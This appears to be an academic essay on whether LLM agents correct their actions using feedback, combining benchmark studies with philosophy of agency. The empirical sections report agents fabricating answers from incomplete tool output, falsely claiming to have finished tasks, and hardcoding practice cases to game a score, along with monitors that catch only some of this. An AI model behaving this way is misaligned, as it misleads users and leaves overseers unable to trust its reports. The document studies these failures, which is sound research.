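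### Retrying and correcting

A darts player who cannot see the board could keep throwing until a friend tells her she has hit it. The friend's reports affect whether she throws again, but not how she throws. A player who sees her dart land low and aims higher is correcting her throw, and only this kind of response looks like guidance.

It can be hard to tell from an agent's behavior whether it is correcting an error or changing its command at random. *DeployBench* (2026), which tests agents on installing research software, sorts what they do after a failed command into categories that include inspecting the error, adapting the command and looping without meaningful change. These categories separate agents that respond to a failure from agents that get stuck. But "adapting" includes any change before a retry, so random changes would also count.

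A better test is to change the error message and see whether the next attempt is less successful. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave small programming models 378 short exercises and let them retry failed exercises up to eight times, under one of four conditions. In the first, the model started afresh from the original exercise. In the second, it saw the failed program and only a notice that it was wrong. In the third, it saw the failed program and the real test output. In the fourth, it also had to diagnose the failure in words. The table gives the percentage of exercises solved, by the number of parameters in the model.

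| What the model saw on a retry | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the exercise | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and a bare notice | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, plus a written diagnosis | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

Starting over worked best for the two smaller models and about as well as anything else for the largest. The real test output was never significantly better than the bare notice. But if Verma had compared the smallest model's retries only with its single attempts, the test output would have seemed to add 12.2 points.

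When the models were shown their own failed program, between 33 and 68 per cent of their retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2 to 14 per cent when they started afresh. Verma calls this anchoring. It did less harm to models whose first attempts were better, which makes sense, since a nearly correct program needs only small changes.

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, ran a sharper version of this test on mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They showed a model one of its failed proofs together with either the checker's real error message or an error message from a different problem. Qwen3.6-27B, a general model, had four attempts at each of 167 hard problems:

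| What the model saw | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Only the problem and an instruction to prove it | 45 |
| Its failed proof | 18 |
| Its failed proof and the real error | 40 |
| Its failed proof and another problem's error | 26 or 27 |

The real error helped much more than a wrong one, so this model was correcting its proofs, not just retrying. But most of the benefit came from 50 problems in which the failed proof used an obsolete version of Lean, and the model may often have corrected these by switching to the current version. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a smaller model specialised in proofs, did not benefit from the real error. It solved 12 of 137 problems with its failed proof and the real error, 14 with the failed proof alone and 34 when it simply tried again.

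Even Qwen did no better by correcting its proofs than by starting afresh. Over 64 attempts at 11 problems, it succeeded 44.5 per cent of the time when it could see its earlier proofs and their errors, and 62.8 per cent when each attempt was independent. With so few problems, that difference could be due to chance. DeepSeek-Prover succeeded 24.5 per cent of the time when it could see its earlier attempts and 75.3 per cent when each was independent, a gap too large to be due to chance.

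These experiments favour retrying because both used a reliable outside check, so q was close to 1 and any success counted. An attempt at a proof also uses few resources and has no lasting effects, whereas an agent that has sent a customer the wrong invoice cannot simply start again and has to correct the mistake. The models were small, or in Qwen's case answered without first reasoning at length, so larger reasoning models may use error messages better.

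Feedback may help by giving general advice rather than information about the particular failure. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) studied models that write programs to control robots. Feedback after a failure worked better than simply trying again, but fixed advice and feedback from other failures worked about as well. Giving the advice before the first attempt led to similar overall success and used fewer tokens. In that setting, the apparent correction was mostly instruction that the model could have received at the start.

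Feedback seems to help most when it gives the model information it could not have worked out. *Fly-by-Code* (2026) had models write programs for flying robots that handle objects, in six simulated tasks. The models succeeded 31.7 per cent of the time with feedback only on how each attempt ended, and 48.3 per cent with a record of what happened during the attempt. When the model could also write programs to look at the scene from a better angle, or to push something and see whether it moved, success rose to 75 per cent. A model can often find an error in a program by rereading it, but it needs feedback to learn whether a gripper has slipped off a box.

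*AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether programming agents can build other agents, describes one case of such a correction. All 50 test cases had scored 0. The programming agent worked out that its program was leaving a required password-like credential out of its requests, and added it. Retrying without that diagnosis might have produced the right request, but only by luck.

### Running the code or only reading it

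If an agent succeeds because of feedback, it should do much worse without it. Lin and colleagues tested this with 200 real faults in open-source software, taken from two versions of the SWE-bench collection. Each fault comes with official tests for checking whether a repair works. Three agents tried to repair every fault twice. In one attempt they were free to run code. In the other they were told not to run tests or project programs, and they lacked the additional software that the projects need.

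| Agent and model | First 100 faults: without, with | Second 100 faults: without, with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 63, 64 | 64, 67 |
| Codex (GPT-5.2) | 74, 73 | 73, 75 |
| OpenCode (Qwen2.5-Coder-32B) | 7, 6 | 13, 14 |

Across the first two agents, the average gain from running code was 1.25 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With 100 faults in each comparison, the study could not rule out a gain of a few points, but it did rule out a large one for these agents and faults. Claude Code used less than half as many tokens when it could not run code.

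The agents without execution could still search the project, open files and read what they had changed, so they were not working in an open loop. Because the experiment removed only the feedback from execution, it does not show that an agent would do equally well if it had to write the whole repair in one completion.

The difference may be small partly because the models can predict the test results. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes a system in which a model works through a program line by line, as the computer would, and predicts whether the program will pass its tests. On short exercises its predictions were more than 98 per cent accurate by two standard measures. Like the brain's predictions about an unseen hand, these predictions miss the effect of anything the model doesn't know about, such as a renamed file.

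The agents' own tests also missed many failures. Lin and colleagues examined runs in which an agent had tested its patch for a fault that it failed to repair both with and without execution. In 81 per cent of these cases for Claude Code and all of them for Codex, at least one of the agent's tests had passed, but the repair then failed the official tests. An agent that misunderstands a fault will probably write a test based on the same misunderstanding. In the calculation, running a test raises q only if the test can detect the failure.

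### Tools that fail and tools that mislead

Kaynar and colleagues gave four agents 30 tasks that involved reading files, searching databases and requesting data from a server, and deliberately made one of the tools fail in one of nine ways. Each task had another route to the right answer. The researchers then compared 2,100 final answers with the true ones.

The agents reached the right answer in 45.6 per cent of runs. In 17.3 per cent they asserted something wrong or unsupported, which the researchers call fabrication, and in the rest they admitted failure or gave no result. What they did depended heavily on how the tool failed:

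| What the tool did | Right answer | Fabrication | No answer or admitted failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned incomplete or altered data, with no error | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Took too long to respond | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Demanded a login | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Refused permission to read a file | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, the tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars when the true figure was 48,750. To check that the misleading data caused the fabrication, the researchers kept everything else the same and replaced the incomplete data with a plain refusal. Fabrication fell from 35.2 to 16 per cent.

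When a tool kept failing visibly, agents that repeated the same command at least three times fabricated an answer in 7 per cent of runs, compared with 20.7 per cent for agents that repeated it once or not at all. The agents that kept repeating the command rarely succeeded, however, and 82.2 per cent of their runs ended without a result. Repeating the command could not have worked, so an agent could succeed only by finding another way to get the data.

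The incomplete table gives the agent false feedback, like the mirrors that mislead Aguilar's patient about the position of her arm. A captain is still steering the ship when a hidden magnet turns the compass, although the ship is going to the wrong place. Similarly, the agent with half a table may have compared its result with its goal and found nothing to correct. Its wrong total shows that it has less control over reaching the right answer, but not that it would have ignored an error it could see.

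Visible errors are a better test of whether the result affects what the agent does next, and in those cases it usually did. Most agents that met a locked file stopped and admitted failure, which was an appropriate response to the result but not a correction towards the goal. This was partly because the researchers had blocked the most direct repair, changing the file's permissions. When they allowed it, DeepSeek-V4, a reasoning model, went from 9.7 to 81.9 per cent correct answers, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B went from none to 4.2 per cent. So an agent may fail to correct an error because it lacks a suitable command or because it doesn't use the one it has.

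Written reasoning, the feature that ReAct introduced, seems to help agents notice problems. When the researchers made the agents act without it, they gave correct answers just as often, but fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent. An instruction to report missing data honestly reduced fabrication to 13.7 per cent overall, but did not reduce it when data were incomplete, presumably because agents can't report missing rows they haven't noticed.

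Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor, made up of a stronger model and some ordinary programs. In an early version, the model judged whether an answer was made up, and it rejected right answers almost as often as wrong ones. The final version checks whether the main figures in the answer appear in what the tools returned, and recalculates totals. It raised the share of right answers from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent and reduced fabrication to 10.8 per cent. With incomplete data, however, fabrication fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent. The agent had correctly added up the rows it received, so the monitor found no mismatch.

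### Reporting success that did not happen

In the calculation, an agent that misses a failure stops and reports success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured how often agents do this by comparing their final claims with the actual state of the software they were working on. In AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, agents that explicitly announce completion falsely claimed success in 75.8 per cent of their failures. The rate ranged from 13 to 89 per cent across models.

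An agent that notices most of its failures can still falsely claim success in a high share of its failed runs. In the calculation, the agent notices 80 per cent of its failures, yet about 78 per cent of its failed runs end with a false claim of success. When the agent notices a failure, it tries again and often succeeds, so the failures that remain are mostly the ones it missed.

In AppWorld, the agents that falsely claimed success typically looked at the state of the app, changed nothing and then announced that they had finished. For example, an agent asked to cancel a booking might open the booking, read it and report that it has cancelled it. Agents did this more often on easy tasks. This suggests a worse problem than occasionally missing a failure, because the agent made no attempt whose result it could check. A second model judging these runs often failed to catch the false claims, because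 it tended to treat long and complicated activity as a sign of success.

Developers report the same problem in their own models. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic measures false claims of completion and acknowledges that its Opus 5 model can pass on claims from agents working under it without verifying them. OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the undesirable behaviours of GPT-5.6 when programming.

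An agent that gives a false report may still have used feedback, since it might correct its work for an hour and then exaggerate the result. But an agent that stops once it has written that the job is done, whatever the state of the world, has nothing to compare with its goal when it stops, which is when the comparison matters most.

### Keeping the goal

An agent's goal is a few lines of text at the start of a record that grows with every command and result. Unlike a thermostat, whose goal stays set on its dial however long the heating runs, an agent can lose its goal because other text crowds it out or because something easier to measure takes its place.

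Lin and colleagues found signs that extra feedback hindered the weakest of their three agents, whose model could take in only about 65,000 tokens. The agent produced a patch for 150 of the 200 faults when its budget allowed one test run, but for only 106 when it had unlimited runs, as test output filled the available space.

The goal can also stay in the text but have too little influence. In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai 2027), agents handled customer-service tasks using a description of how the parts of the system affect one another. Highlighting the current goal, with the description unchanged, raised success from 45 to 75 per cent when the description was accurate, and from 45 to 60 per cent when the agents had learned it from their own experience.

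*AgentSWE* describes a clear case of a substitute goal. The programming agent had to build a system that answers questions about business databases, and after each of ten rounds it received a score on two practice cases. The score rose from 38 to 99 and ended at 96. But the program it delivered recognised phrases from the practice cases and ran database searches written specially for them, so it was of no use in the final test, which covered other databases. The loop worked very well as a control system, but the error it reduced was the distance from a high score, not from a working system.

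That case resembles the reasoning models that carefully checked their working on a question researchers had planted. In both, the guidance is towards something other than what the user asked for. A perturbation test can reveal this if it changes the goal and the score separately, for example by changing what the user wants, leaving the practice score unchanged, and seeing which one the agent follows.

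Drift from the question also matters in shorter runs. One check in the monitor of Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the final answer addressed a materially different question from the one the user had asked. With this check, 56.3 per cent of answers were right and 10.8 per cent were fabricated, compared with 54.7 and 13.4 per cent without it. The check covers only the final answer, so it can't show when an agent lost the goal or whether it later recovered it. None of these experiments establishes how often agents lose a goal over hundreds of steps.

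### Taking one's own actions as evidence

The 2021 technical report *Shaking the foundations* gives a theoretical reason to expect trouble from feedback in language models. It argues that when a model trained only to predict what people do acts itself, it will treat its own actions as evidence about the world.

In the report's main example, there are two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The records do not include what the expert was told. From them, the model learns that people open each box half the time and always find a prize. If the expert opens box 1, the model can correctly infer that the prize is there. By Bayes' rule,

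P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 1

Now the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. If it then makes the same inference, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that. The correct probability is still 0.5, since the model's random choice carries no information about the prize. The expert's choice was informative because it depended on where the prize was.

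The remedy in theory is to treat one's own actions as interventions, meaning changes that come from outside the system and so tell one nothing about its hidden causes. Writing "do" for an intervention,

P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = 0.5

An agent that reasons this way still learns from what it finds in the box. In a simulation with a five-armed slot machine, a model that treated its choices as evidence often kept repeating them. In one run it pulled the same inferior arm 19 times out of 20 and won five times. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it tried more arms and settled on the best one in all three runs shown in the report.

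The argument applies to language because people write with knowledge that their text does not contain. If a model guesses that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, the guess becomes part of the text it continues from. If a person who had seen the menu wrote the same sentence, it would be good evidence about the menu. The model may therefore continue as if it had seen the menu, even after a customer has told it that the restaurant serves tacos.

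According to the report, the problem disappears if no hidden cause affects both the recorded actions and their results, and it shrinks if the model's observations reveal the hidden cause. Opening the box and finding a frog, for example, corrects the mistake. A tool loop therefore offers some protection, since it keeps adding text that does not come from the model. The argument covers only purely predictive training, not the reinforcement learning that developers now add.

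Later experiments only partly fit the argument. The models that Verma and Li and Li tested repeated their own failed attempts much more often than they produced the same attempts afresh, as one would expect if an attempt counted as evidence of what the right answer looks like. DeepSeek-Prover repeated its failed proof 60.8 per cent of the time when shown that proof, and 1.6 per cent of the time when shown another theorem's failed proof instead. But a model might also copy a proof because the proof is in front of it and fits the problem. To separate these explanations, one would have to present the same failed proof as somebody else's work.

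Tsui made that kind of comparison with planted errors. The blind spot he found fits the prediction that models trust their own writing too much, but it doesn't fit the proposed cause, because a model that failed to distinguish its own text from other people's should have had no blind spot. At least some models therefore show the excessive trust that the 2021 argument predicts, but nobody has shown that confusion about hidden causes produces it.

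### Prediction with and without control

Song and Cai start from the same distinction between observing an action and carrying it out. Suppose that in an online shop's records, a payment update usually comes just before a parcel ships. A model can predict this sequence well and still be wrong about what will happen if the agent updates the payment itself, because something else, such as a manager's approval, may have caused both. They prove that when such a hidden cause exists, even the best predictor of the records still has some error in predicting the results of the agent's own actions, however many records it learns from.

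In a simulation, the researchers increased the influence of the hidden cause from 0 to 1. The squared error of the ordinary predictor rose from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model that knew the true causal structure stayed at 0.04. This confirms the mathematics, but the researchers built the hidden cause into the simulation, so the result does not show how often real agents face one. The causal model's advantage also shrank by about half when the observed actions revealed more about the hidden cause, as one would expect from the 2021 report.

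Their own system, CausalCompose, gives an agent a model of how the parts of its environment affect each other. It has two modes. In the prediction-only mode, the system works out the consequences of actions but does not change what the agent does. In the control mode, it takes part in every step:

1. The language model proposes an action.
2. The system checks whether the action's prerequisites hold, and predicts its effects.
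3. It sends the action back for revision if a prerequisite is missing or the predicted effects conflict.
4. Otherwise the agent carries out the action, and the system compares the result with the prediction.
5. The difference between the two goes into the next decision.

Unlike the brain's unchecked prediction of where the hand is, CausalCompose's prediction is compared with the actual result at every step, so errors show up before the next action.

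The complete system did better than an agent without a causal model. It succeeded in 49.6 per cent of household tasks in a text-based simulation, against 41.8 per cent for the other agent, and in 54.9 per cent of retail customer-service tasks, against 38.1 per cent. But the two agents differ in both the causal model and the control. Song and Cai do not report how CausalCompose's two modes compare on the same tasks, which would show what closing the loop adds.

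The nearest evidence comes from simpler versions with a causal description that people had written by hand, which the researchers ran with and without control:

| Tasks | Without control | With control |
|---|---|---|
| Household | 45.5% | 42.5% |
| Retail service | 38.1% | 47.6% |
| Airline service | 19.1% | 14.3% |

Control was associated with better results in retail and worse results in the other two. The differences are small in absolute terms. The household figures correspond to four tasks out of 134, and the service figures are consistent with one or two tasks out of 21. Song and Cai describe such results as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings.

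In a separate test, giving the agent immediate feedback raised success from 45 to 55 per cent. This is more direct evidence that the result of one action helps the agent choose the next, though again without any measure of uncertainty. A check before each action can also do harm by stopping an agent from doing something that would have worked, much as the early monitor rejected right answers. Feedback improves control only if the comparison is usually right about whether something needs correcting.

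## Whose corrections they are, and what intention lies behind them

When an AI agent looks for customers.txt, fails, and then finds clients.txt, it has corrected a mistake, but a language model chose the commands, a scaffold ran them and returned the results, and a user supplied the goal. When a woman levels a bowl of soup, her eyes, brain and wrist also do different jobs, yet nobody doubts that she is the one who levels it. Frankfurt requires the agent to guide the movement, and Bishop rules out feedback that goes to somebody else's mind instead of the agent's. We can't apply either condition to an AI system until we know which part of it, if any, is the agent.

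### What the agent might be

The corrections may not be the model's own, even though it chooses the commands. A model keeps nothing from one use to the next, which is why *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls it a "stateless inference engine" and treats an agent's behaviour as the joint product of the model and its scaffold. One model can also serve thousands of people at once. If it were the agent, it would be repairing one person's program while drafting another's letter, and nothing in either task could affect the other.

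*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) likewise argues that nobody can credit an agent's results to the model alone. It cites SWE-agent, an early programming agent whose developers designed its commands and feedback for a model and argued that these choices changed how the model behaved. This shows that the scaffold contributes to the agent's success, but not that it is part of the agent, since well-balanced darts also improve a player's throws without being part of the player. A better reason to count the scaffold as part of the agent is that it keeps the record of the request, the commands and the results. Without that record, the model would have no goal to compare a result with, whereas a person keeps her goal in her head.

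*This Is So Claude!* (2026), a philosophical paper on how people recognise an AI character, lists six things an AI "self" might be: the model's weights (its trained numbers), an instance, a collective, a lineage, a character, or a system situated in its scaffold. The choice affects whose mistake is being corrected when a scaffold changes models partway through a task. Suppose a large model writes a plan and makes a mistake at step five, and a cheaper model takes over at step six and corrects it. On one view the paper discusses, a candidate mind lasts only as long as the same model continues, so the cheaper model has corrected somebody else's mistake. If the agent is the model together with its scaffold, the agent has corrected its own mistake.

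Buehler's work on attention suggests a way to decide whose corrections they are. He located an individual's guidance in a central structure that switches between tasks and keeps relevant memories active. In a tool loop, the model does most of the switching and the scaffold holds the memories, so the two together come closest to such a structure. But including the scaffold in the agent does not make everything the scaffold does the agent's action.

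### Four ways of handling one error

Suppose that the scaffold reruns every failed command, up to three times, without involving the model. The error goes to a few lines of ordinary code, which register only that something failed. Rerunning the command can help if a server was briefly busy, but not if the command has the wrong file name. Bishop's condition allows this, because it requires only that if the feedback passes through anyone's central mental processes, they are the agent's, and the code has none. But a thermostat meets the condition in the same way, so meeting it doesn't show much. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) requires an agent to represent how its actions relate to their outcomes, which neither a thermostat nor the retry does. On Frankfurt's account, the retry is purposive, since it compensates for the busy server, but the model doesn't guide it. In this respect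 it is like the widening of a person's pupils, even if we count the scaffold as part of the agent.

Suppose a person reads the error and tells the model to replace "customers" with "clients" in line 3. She works out the correction by comparing the result with what she wanted, and the model receives an instruction but no information about what went wrong. If the agent is the model, with or without its scaffold, Bishop's condition fails for the repair as a whole, because the feedback went to her mind and not to the agent's. She also guides the repair by Frankfurt's standard, as a homeowner guides the building of a wall by telling the builder to move it. The builder still moves the wall on purpose, because the instruction works through his own intentions. The neurophysiologist in Bishop's case, by contrast, steps in after his patient has formed her intentions. So the model could be the agent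 of the smaller action, editing line 3, even if the person is the agent of the larger one. It would be a sign of this if the model, not finding "customers" in line 3, looked for the line that contained it.

A second model could read the error and criticise the first model's work in the person's place. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes an individual agent, which consists mainly of a model and its scaffold, from an agent system, in which several agents work together. If the critic is a separate agent, the feedback has gone to a different agent from the one that acted, but if the whole system is the agent, the feedback has stayed inside it, as when a person checks her own sums. The number of models doesn't settle which description is right, because the critic may be the same model with different instructions.

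It helps more to ask, as Stout does, whose intention takes precedence. Suppose the user asked for a list in alphabetical order, but somebody changes the critic's instructions so that it aims for a list sorted by town. If the first model follows all of the critic's corrections, the list comes out sorted by town and the critic is in control. If the first model replies that the user wanted alphabetical order, the critic has only given advice. The feedback takes the same route in both cases, so the route does not show whose guidance it is. Bishop's condition has the same weakness, as Ruben's example of the nerve-holder who has to adjust his grip suggests.

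Finally, the model may read the error itself, write that the file probably has another name, and revise its plan. This is the strongest case for agency. The feedback reaches whatever selects the next command, so the agent meets both conditions whether we take it to be the model or the model with its scaffold. But the model at step six has nothing from step five except the text. It corrects the earlier plan much as a night nurse corrects the plan the day nurse left on a patient's chart. The two nurses give the patient continuous care only because they share the chart, and a tool loop likewise depends on the record the scaffold keeps.

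A sceptic can object that no model has mental processes. If that is right, neither the model that revises its plan nor the automatic retry meets Bishop's feedback condition, because the feedback doesn't reach a mind in either case. Anyone who thinks the difference between them matters has to find something in the loop that functions as an intention.

### A plan that the model reads again

Mele requires an intention that starts, sustains and guides the action. In a tool loop, the most obvious candidate is the written goal and plan. After the error, the model might write that it will list the files, change the name, run the program and check the order. The scaffold returns this text to the model at every later step. The plan represents actions to take, it lasts as long as the task, and each command matches its next line.

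But a stored plan can do this only while the model is processing it. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes this point about an agent's identity. An instruction to protect privacy is active only if it is in the text the model is currently working from, so keeping it in the system's storage isn't enough. Similarly, a plan in a file is inactive if the scaffold never loads it. A person who intends to go to the pub on Tuesday may simply remember on Tuesday, but the scaffold has to put the plan in front of the model.

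Text also doesn't move anything by itself. A recipe represents the steps of making a meal, but it is not the cook's intention to make the meal, because it doesn't move her to cook. In a tool loop, the text represents the course of action, and the model's trained tendency to continue in line with the text produces the action. If there is an intention here, it requires both the text and the tendency. This is another reason to regard the model together with its scaffold as the agent, if there is one.

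The other candidate for the intention is the model's internal state, such as the activity for "rabbit" that shaped the line of verse. But the model computes this state from the text, so it lasts from one step of a tool loop to the next only if the text produces it again.

Keshet would object that neither candidate means anything to the model, any more than a thermometer's reading means something to the thermometer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an answer that Grindrod bases on Ruth Millikan's theory of language. On that theory, words are about the world if they do their job by mapping onto states of the world, and a model's words may well do so. The paper replies that this leaves open whether the model performs the mapping intentionally, and it finds no strong evidence of genuine intentionality or agency in such systems. That reply may ask too much,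 since people do not intentionally make their beliefs be about things either. If Grindrod is right, the words "change the name to clients.txt" are about that file, and that is enough for a written plan to have content.

The way to test any candidate is to change it mid-task and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly. Two experiments from 2026 do part of this.

### Changing the information that decides a choice

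Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, gave models descriptions of events with separate fields for such things as reasons, memories and vetoes. The model had to choose one of six actions: option A, option B, veto, defer, recall an earlier commitment, or mark the case as invalid. Jia changed the field that should decide the matter, having fixed in advance which action ought to follow. In other trials he changed only an irrelevant detail. The score for each kind of field was

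B = P(right action after a relevant change) − P(different action after an irrelevant change)

A model that followed 95 per cent of relevant changes but changed its choice after 10 per cent of irrelevant ones would score 0.85. This measure improves on Bishop's sensitivity test, because a system that reacts to everything would pass his test but score poorly here.

In four openly available models, accuracy was higher with the right fields than with fields from a different event in all 240 combinations of model, scaffold and type of task, by 89.5 percentage points on average. Removing only the deciding field had a much smaller effect at first, 4.1 points on average. When Jia removed the deciding information more thoroughly in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, its accuracy fell from 99.8 to 3.7 per cent. He then gave two other models different parts of the information and measured how often they chose the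 right action:

| What the model saw | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3-max |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 100% |
| Only the deciding field | 100% | 100% |
| Only how common each action usually was | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| Only the surrounding story | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| A deciding field from another event | 0.8% | 1.7% |

The perfect scores are not very impressive, because the models were following an instruction. The deciding field in this experiment contained the code of the action to choose. Each trial was a single choice, and the experimenter wrote the fields, so the results don't show whether an agent keeps to a plan of its own over many steps. Jia makes no claim about agency or about what happens inside the models.

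When the field came from another event, GPT-5.4-mini did what it indicated in 95.8 per cent of cases, and Qwen3-max in 53.3 per cent. A person who mistakes a stranger's shopping list for her own will probably stop when she reaches an item she has no use for. Jia then added a small program that checked whether the field belonged to the current event and deferred if it didn't. With this check, the foreign field decided the action in 3.3 per cent of cases for both models. In that arrangement, the scaffold, not the model, separates the agent's own plan from somebody else's.

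Jia also tested six models on a more realistic task, finding the file responsible for each of 300 software faults. A statistical predictor of their success, based on factors such as the model's identity and confidence, ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 87.3 per cent of the time (an AUC of 0.873). Adding a measure of how closely the model's choices depended on the deciding information raised this to 93.5 per cent. The result covers only finding the file, which is an early step in a repair.

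### Changing the reasoning or the activity behind it

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, compared edits to a model's written reasoning with edits to its internal activity. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had to cross a small grid, collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it received the whole grid but no record of its earlier steps, reasoned in writing, and moved left, right, up or down.

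To track how a decision formed, the researchers stopped the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose immediately. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The favoured move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through. In 753 decisions, the model also stated a choice in its reasoning, with a sentence like "I'll go left". In all but one of these, its preference had settled before the statement, with a median lead of 523 tokens.

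The written reasoning still strongly influenced the choice. The researchers combined the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. The model gave the move that matched the borrowed reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally made on that grid only 0.13 to 0.17. In another test, they added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched every time if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5 per cent of the time even if that probability was 0.95 or more. Adding a neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6 per cent of cases.

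This is a problem for the idea that the reasoning contains an intention, since intending to do something involves having settled on it. Someone who dropped a plan whenever anybody contradicted her would hardly have settled on it. But the sentence appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a message from somebody else, and a person who found herself thinking that right was correct after all might well turn right.

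Edits to the internal activity had much less effect. The researchers could predict fairly well how settled the model's decision was from the activity over the last 12 tokens, but adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as adding a random pattern of equal size. Replacing all the activity over those 12 tokens with activity from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8 per cent of cases.

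The comparison is uneven. The borrowed reasoning replaced everything the model had written so far, whereas the edits to its activity covered only 12 tokens, and the model could still draw on the rest of the text. Text can also affect a choice only through internal activity. So the experiment shows that the reasoning is an effective place to intervene, but not that an intention is located there rather than in the activity. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that the activity they failed to exploit may still play a causal role.

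The "gap" in the title measures how far the model's moves fall short of what it seems to know. For each move a, let V(a) be the expected value of the square it leads to, given where the model's activity implies that it is. Then

gap = (highest V(a) among the four moves) − V(the move it made)

The average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, although its position became harder to read from its activity. The values are rough, because the researchers inferred them from the model's own moves, and the inferred values correctly predicted only 45 per cent of new moves after reasoning. Three individual cases are clearer, in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then moved into it. Information can reach a system without guiding it, so a condition that concerns only where feedback goes is too weak.

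Neither experiment changes a plan mid-run. An experimenter could let an agent work through ten steps on its list of customers, then change "alphabetical" to "by town" in its written plan, leaving the user's request unchanged. If the agent's next commands sort by town, the plan guides the work, but no further intention governs the plan. If the agent notices the conflict and restores the plan, the request is acting as a distal intention does in Pacherie's model, keeping the more immediate intention consistent with it. If the agent carries on alphabetically and never mentions the change, the written plan was not guiding it. As a control, the experimenter would have to reword the plan without changing its meaning, to check that the agent doesn't react to every edit.

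### Acting and being an agent

All this assumes that the system might be an agent. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, begins with Frankfurt's problem of distinguishing what an agent does from what merely happens to it, and points out that the first question is whether the system can act at all. Philosophers rarely ask this because they mostly discuss healthy adults. We could distinguish an AI system's learned outputs from those caused by a faulty circuit, but that would not show that the system was active in producing the learned ones.

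Wong describes two ways of answering the prior question. We can study the inner organisation of clear cases, such as people, and look for something similar elsewhere, but this risks excluding agents with an unfamiliar design. Or we can ask whether a system's behaviour makes sense only if we credit it with beliefs and desires, but this risks seeing agents everywhere, since people attribute agency even to simple shapes moving on a screen. Wong thinks we need both methods. ChatGPT's training gives it goals in some sense, but Wong doubted its agency partly because it did poorly on puzzles that test abstract reasoning, such as François Chollet's ARC. That evidence is out of date, because later models have done far better on the first version of ARC. The question about inner organisation remains, and experiments that change a plan or an internal state bear on it, because they link part of the system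 to its behaviour.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, urge people to stop treating language-model agents as normal agents. They hold that an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, continue through a run, remain the same across runs, and not contradict itself. Language models have trouble meeting these conditions because they keep no state, choose words partly at random, can produce very different output after small changes in wording, and deal with the world only through text. Perrier and Bennett think scaffolds reduce these problems but don't solve them, because a memory store only gives the model more text and one contradictory token can undo a plan.

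They consider the objection that people are inconsistent too, and answer that a person persists however others describe her, whereas the identity of a language-model agent depends on text. They do not oppose using such agents, but want developers to measure how stable the agents are. Much of their case concerns whether the same agent still exists tomorrow. To perform a single action, an agent only has to last until it finishes, and the record can provide that much continuity. Their point about wording is more damaging, since an agent whose commands changed with the phrasing of its plan would not be following the plan's content. Experiments have to establish how far this happens. In Jia's narrow tests, rephrasing the prompts left accuracy within the limits he had set beforehand.

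van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a threshold that an artificial system could meet without being alive or conscious. What an agent does, and which goals it forms, must always depend on its own accessible history, its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can act, which it can extend) and its environment, and its actions must change these in turn. They apply this to two systems from 2023. In Smallville, a simulated town, each character has a language model and a growing record of its experiences. One character planned a Valentine's party, and others changed their plans for the day after she invited them. Coscientist, which designs and runs chemistry experiments, can act in a real laboratory, but it has four fixed tools and starts afresh after each experiment. Neither was an agent in the real world, they concluded, but a system with Smallville's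 memory and extendable tools like Coscientist's could be one. They thought that such systems might exist by the time their paper came out.

Their threshold concerns a system's whole history, not its control of any one action. If Coscientist corrected a wrong quantity halfway through an experiment, losing the record that evening would not make the correction any less closely tied to its goal. A system with a rich history could also still do things by accident. They also deny that single-celled organisms are agents, arguing that their reactions depend on their kind and not on individual experience. By that reasoning, a newly hatched spider stalking its first prey may not be an agent, though Frankfurt would say that it guides its legs.

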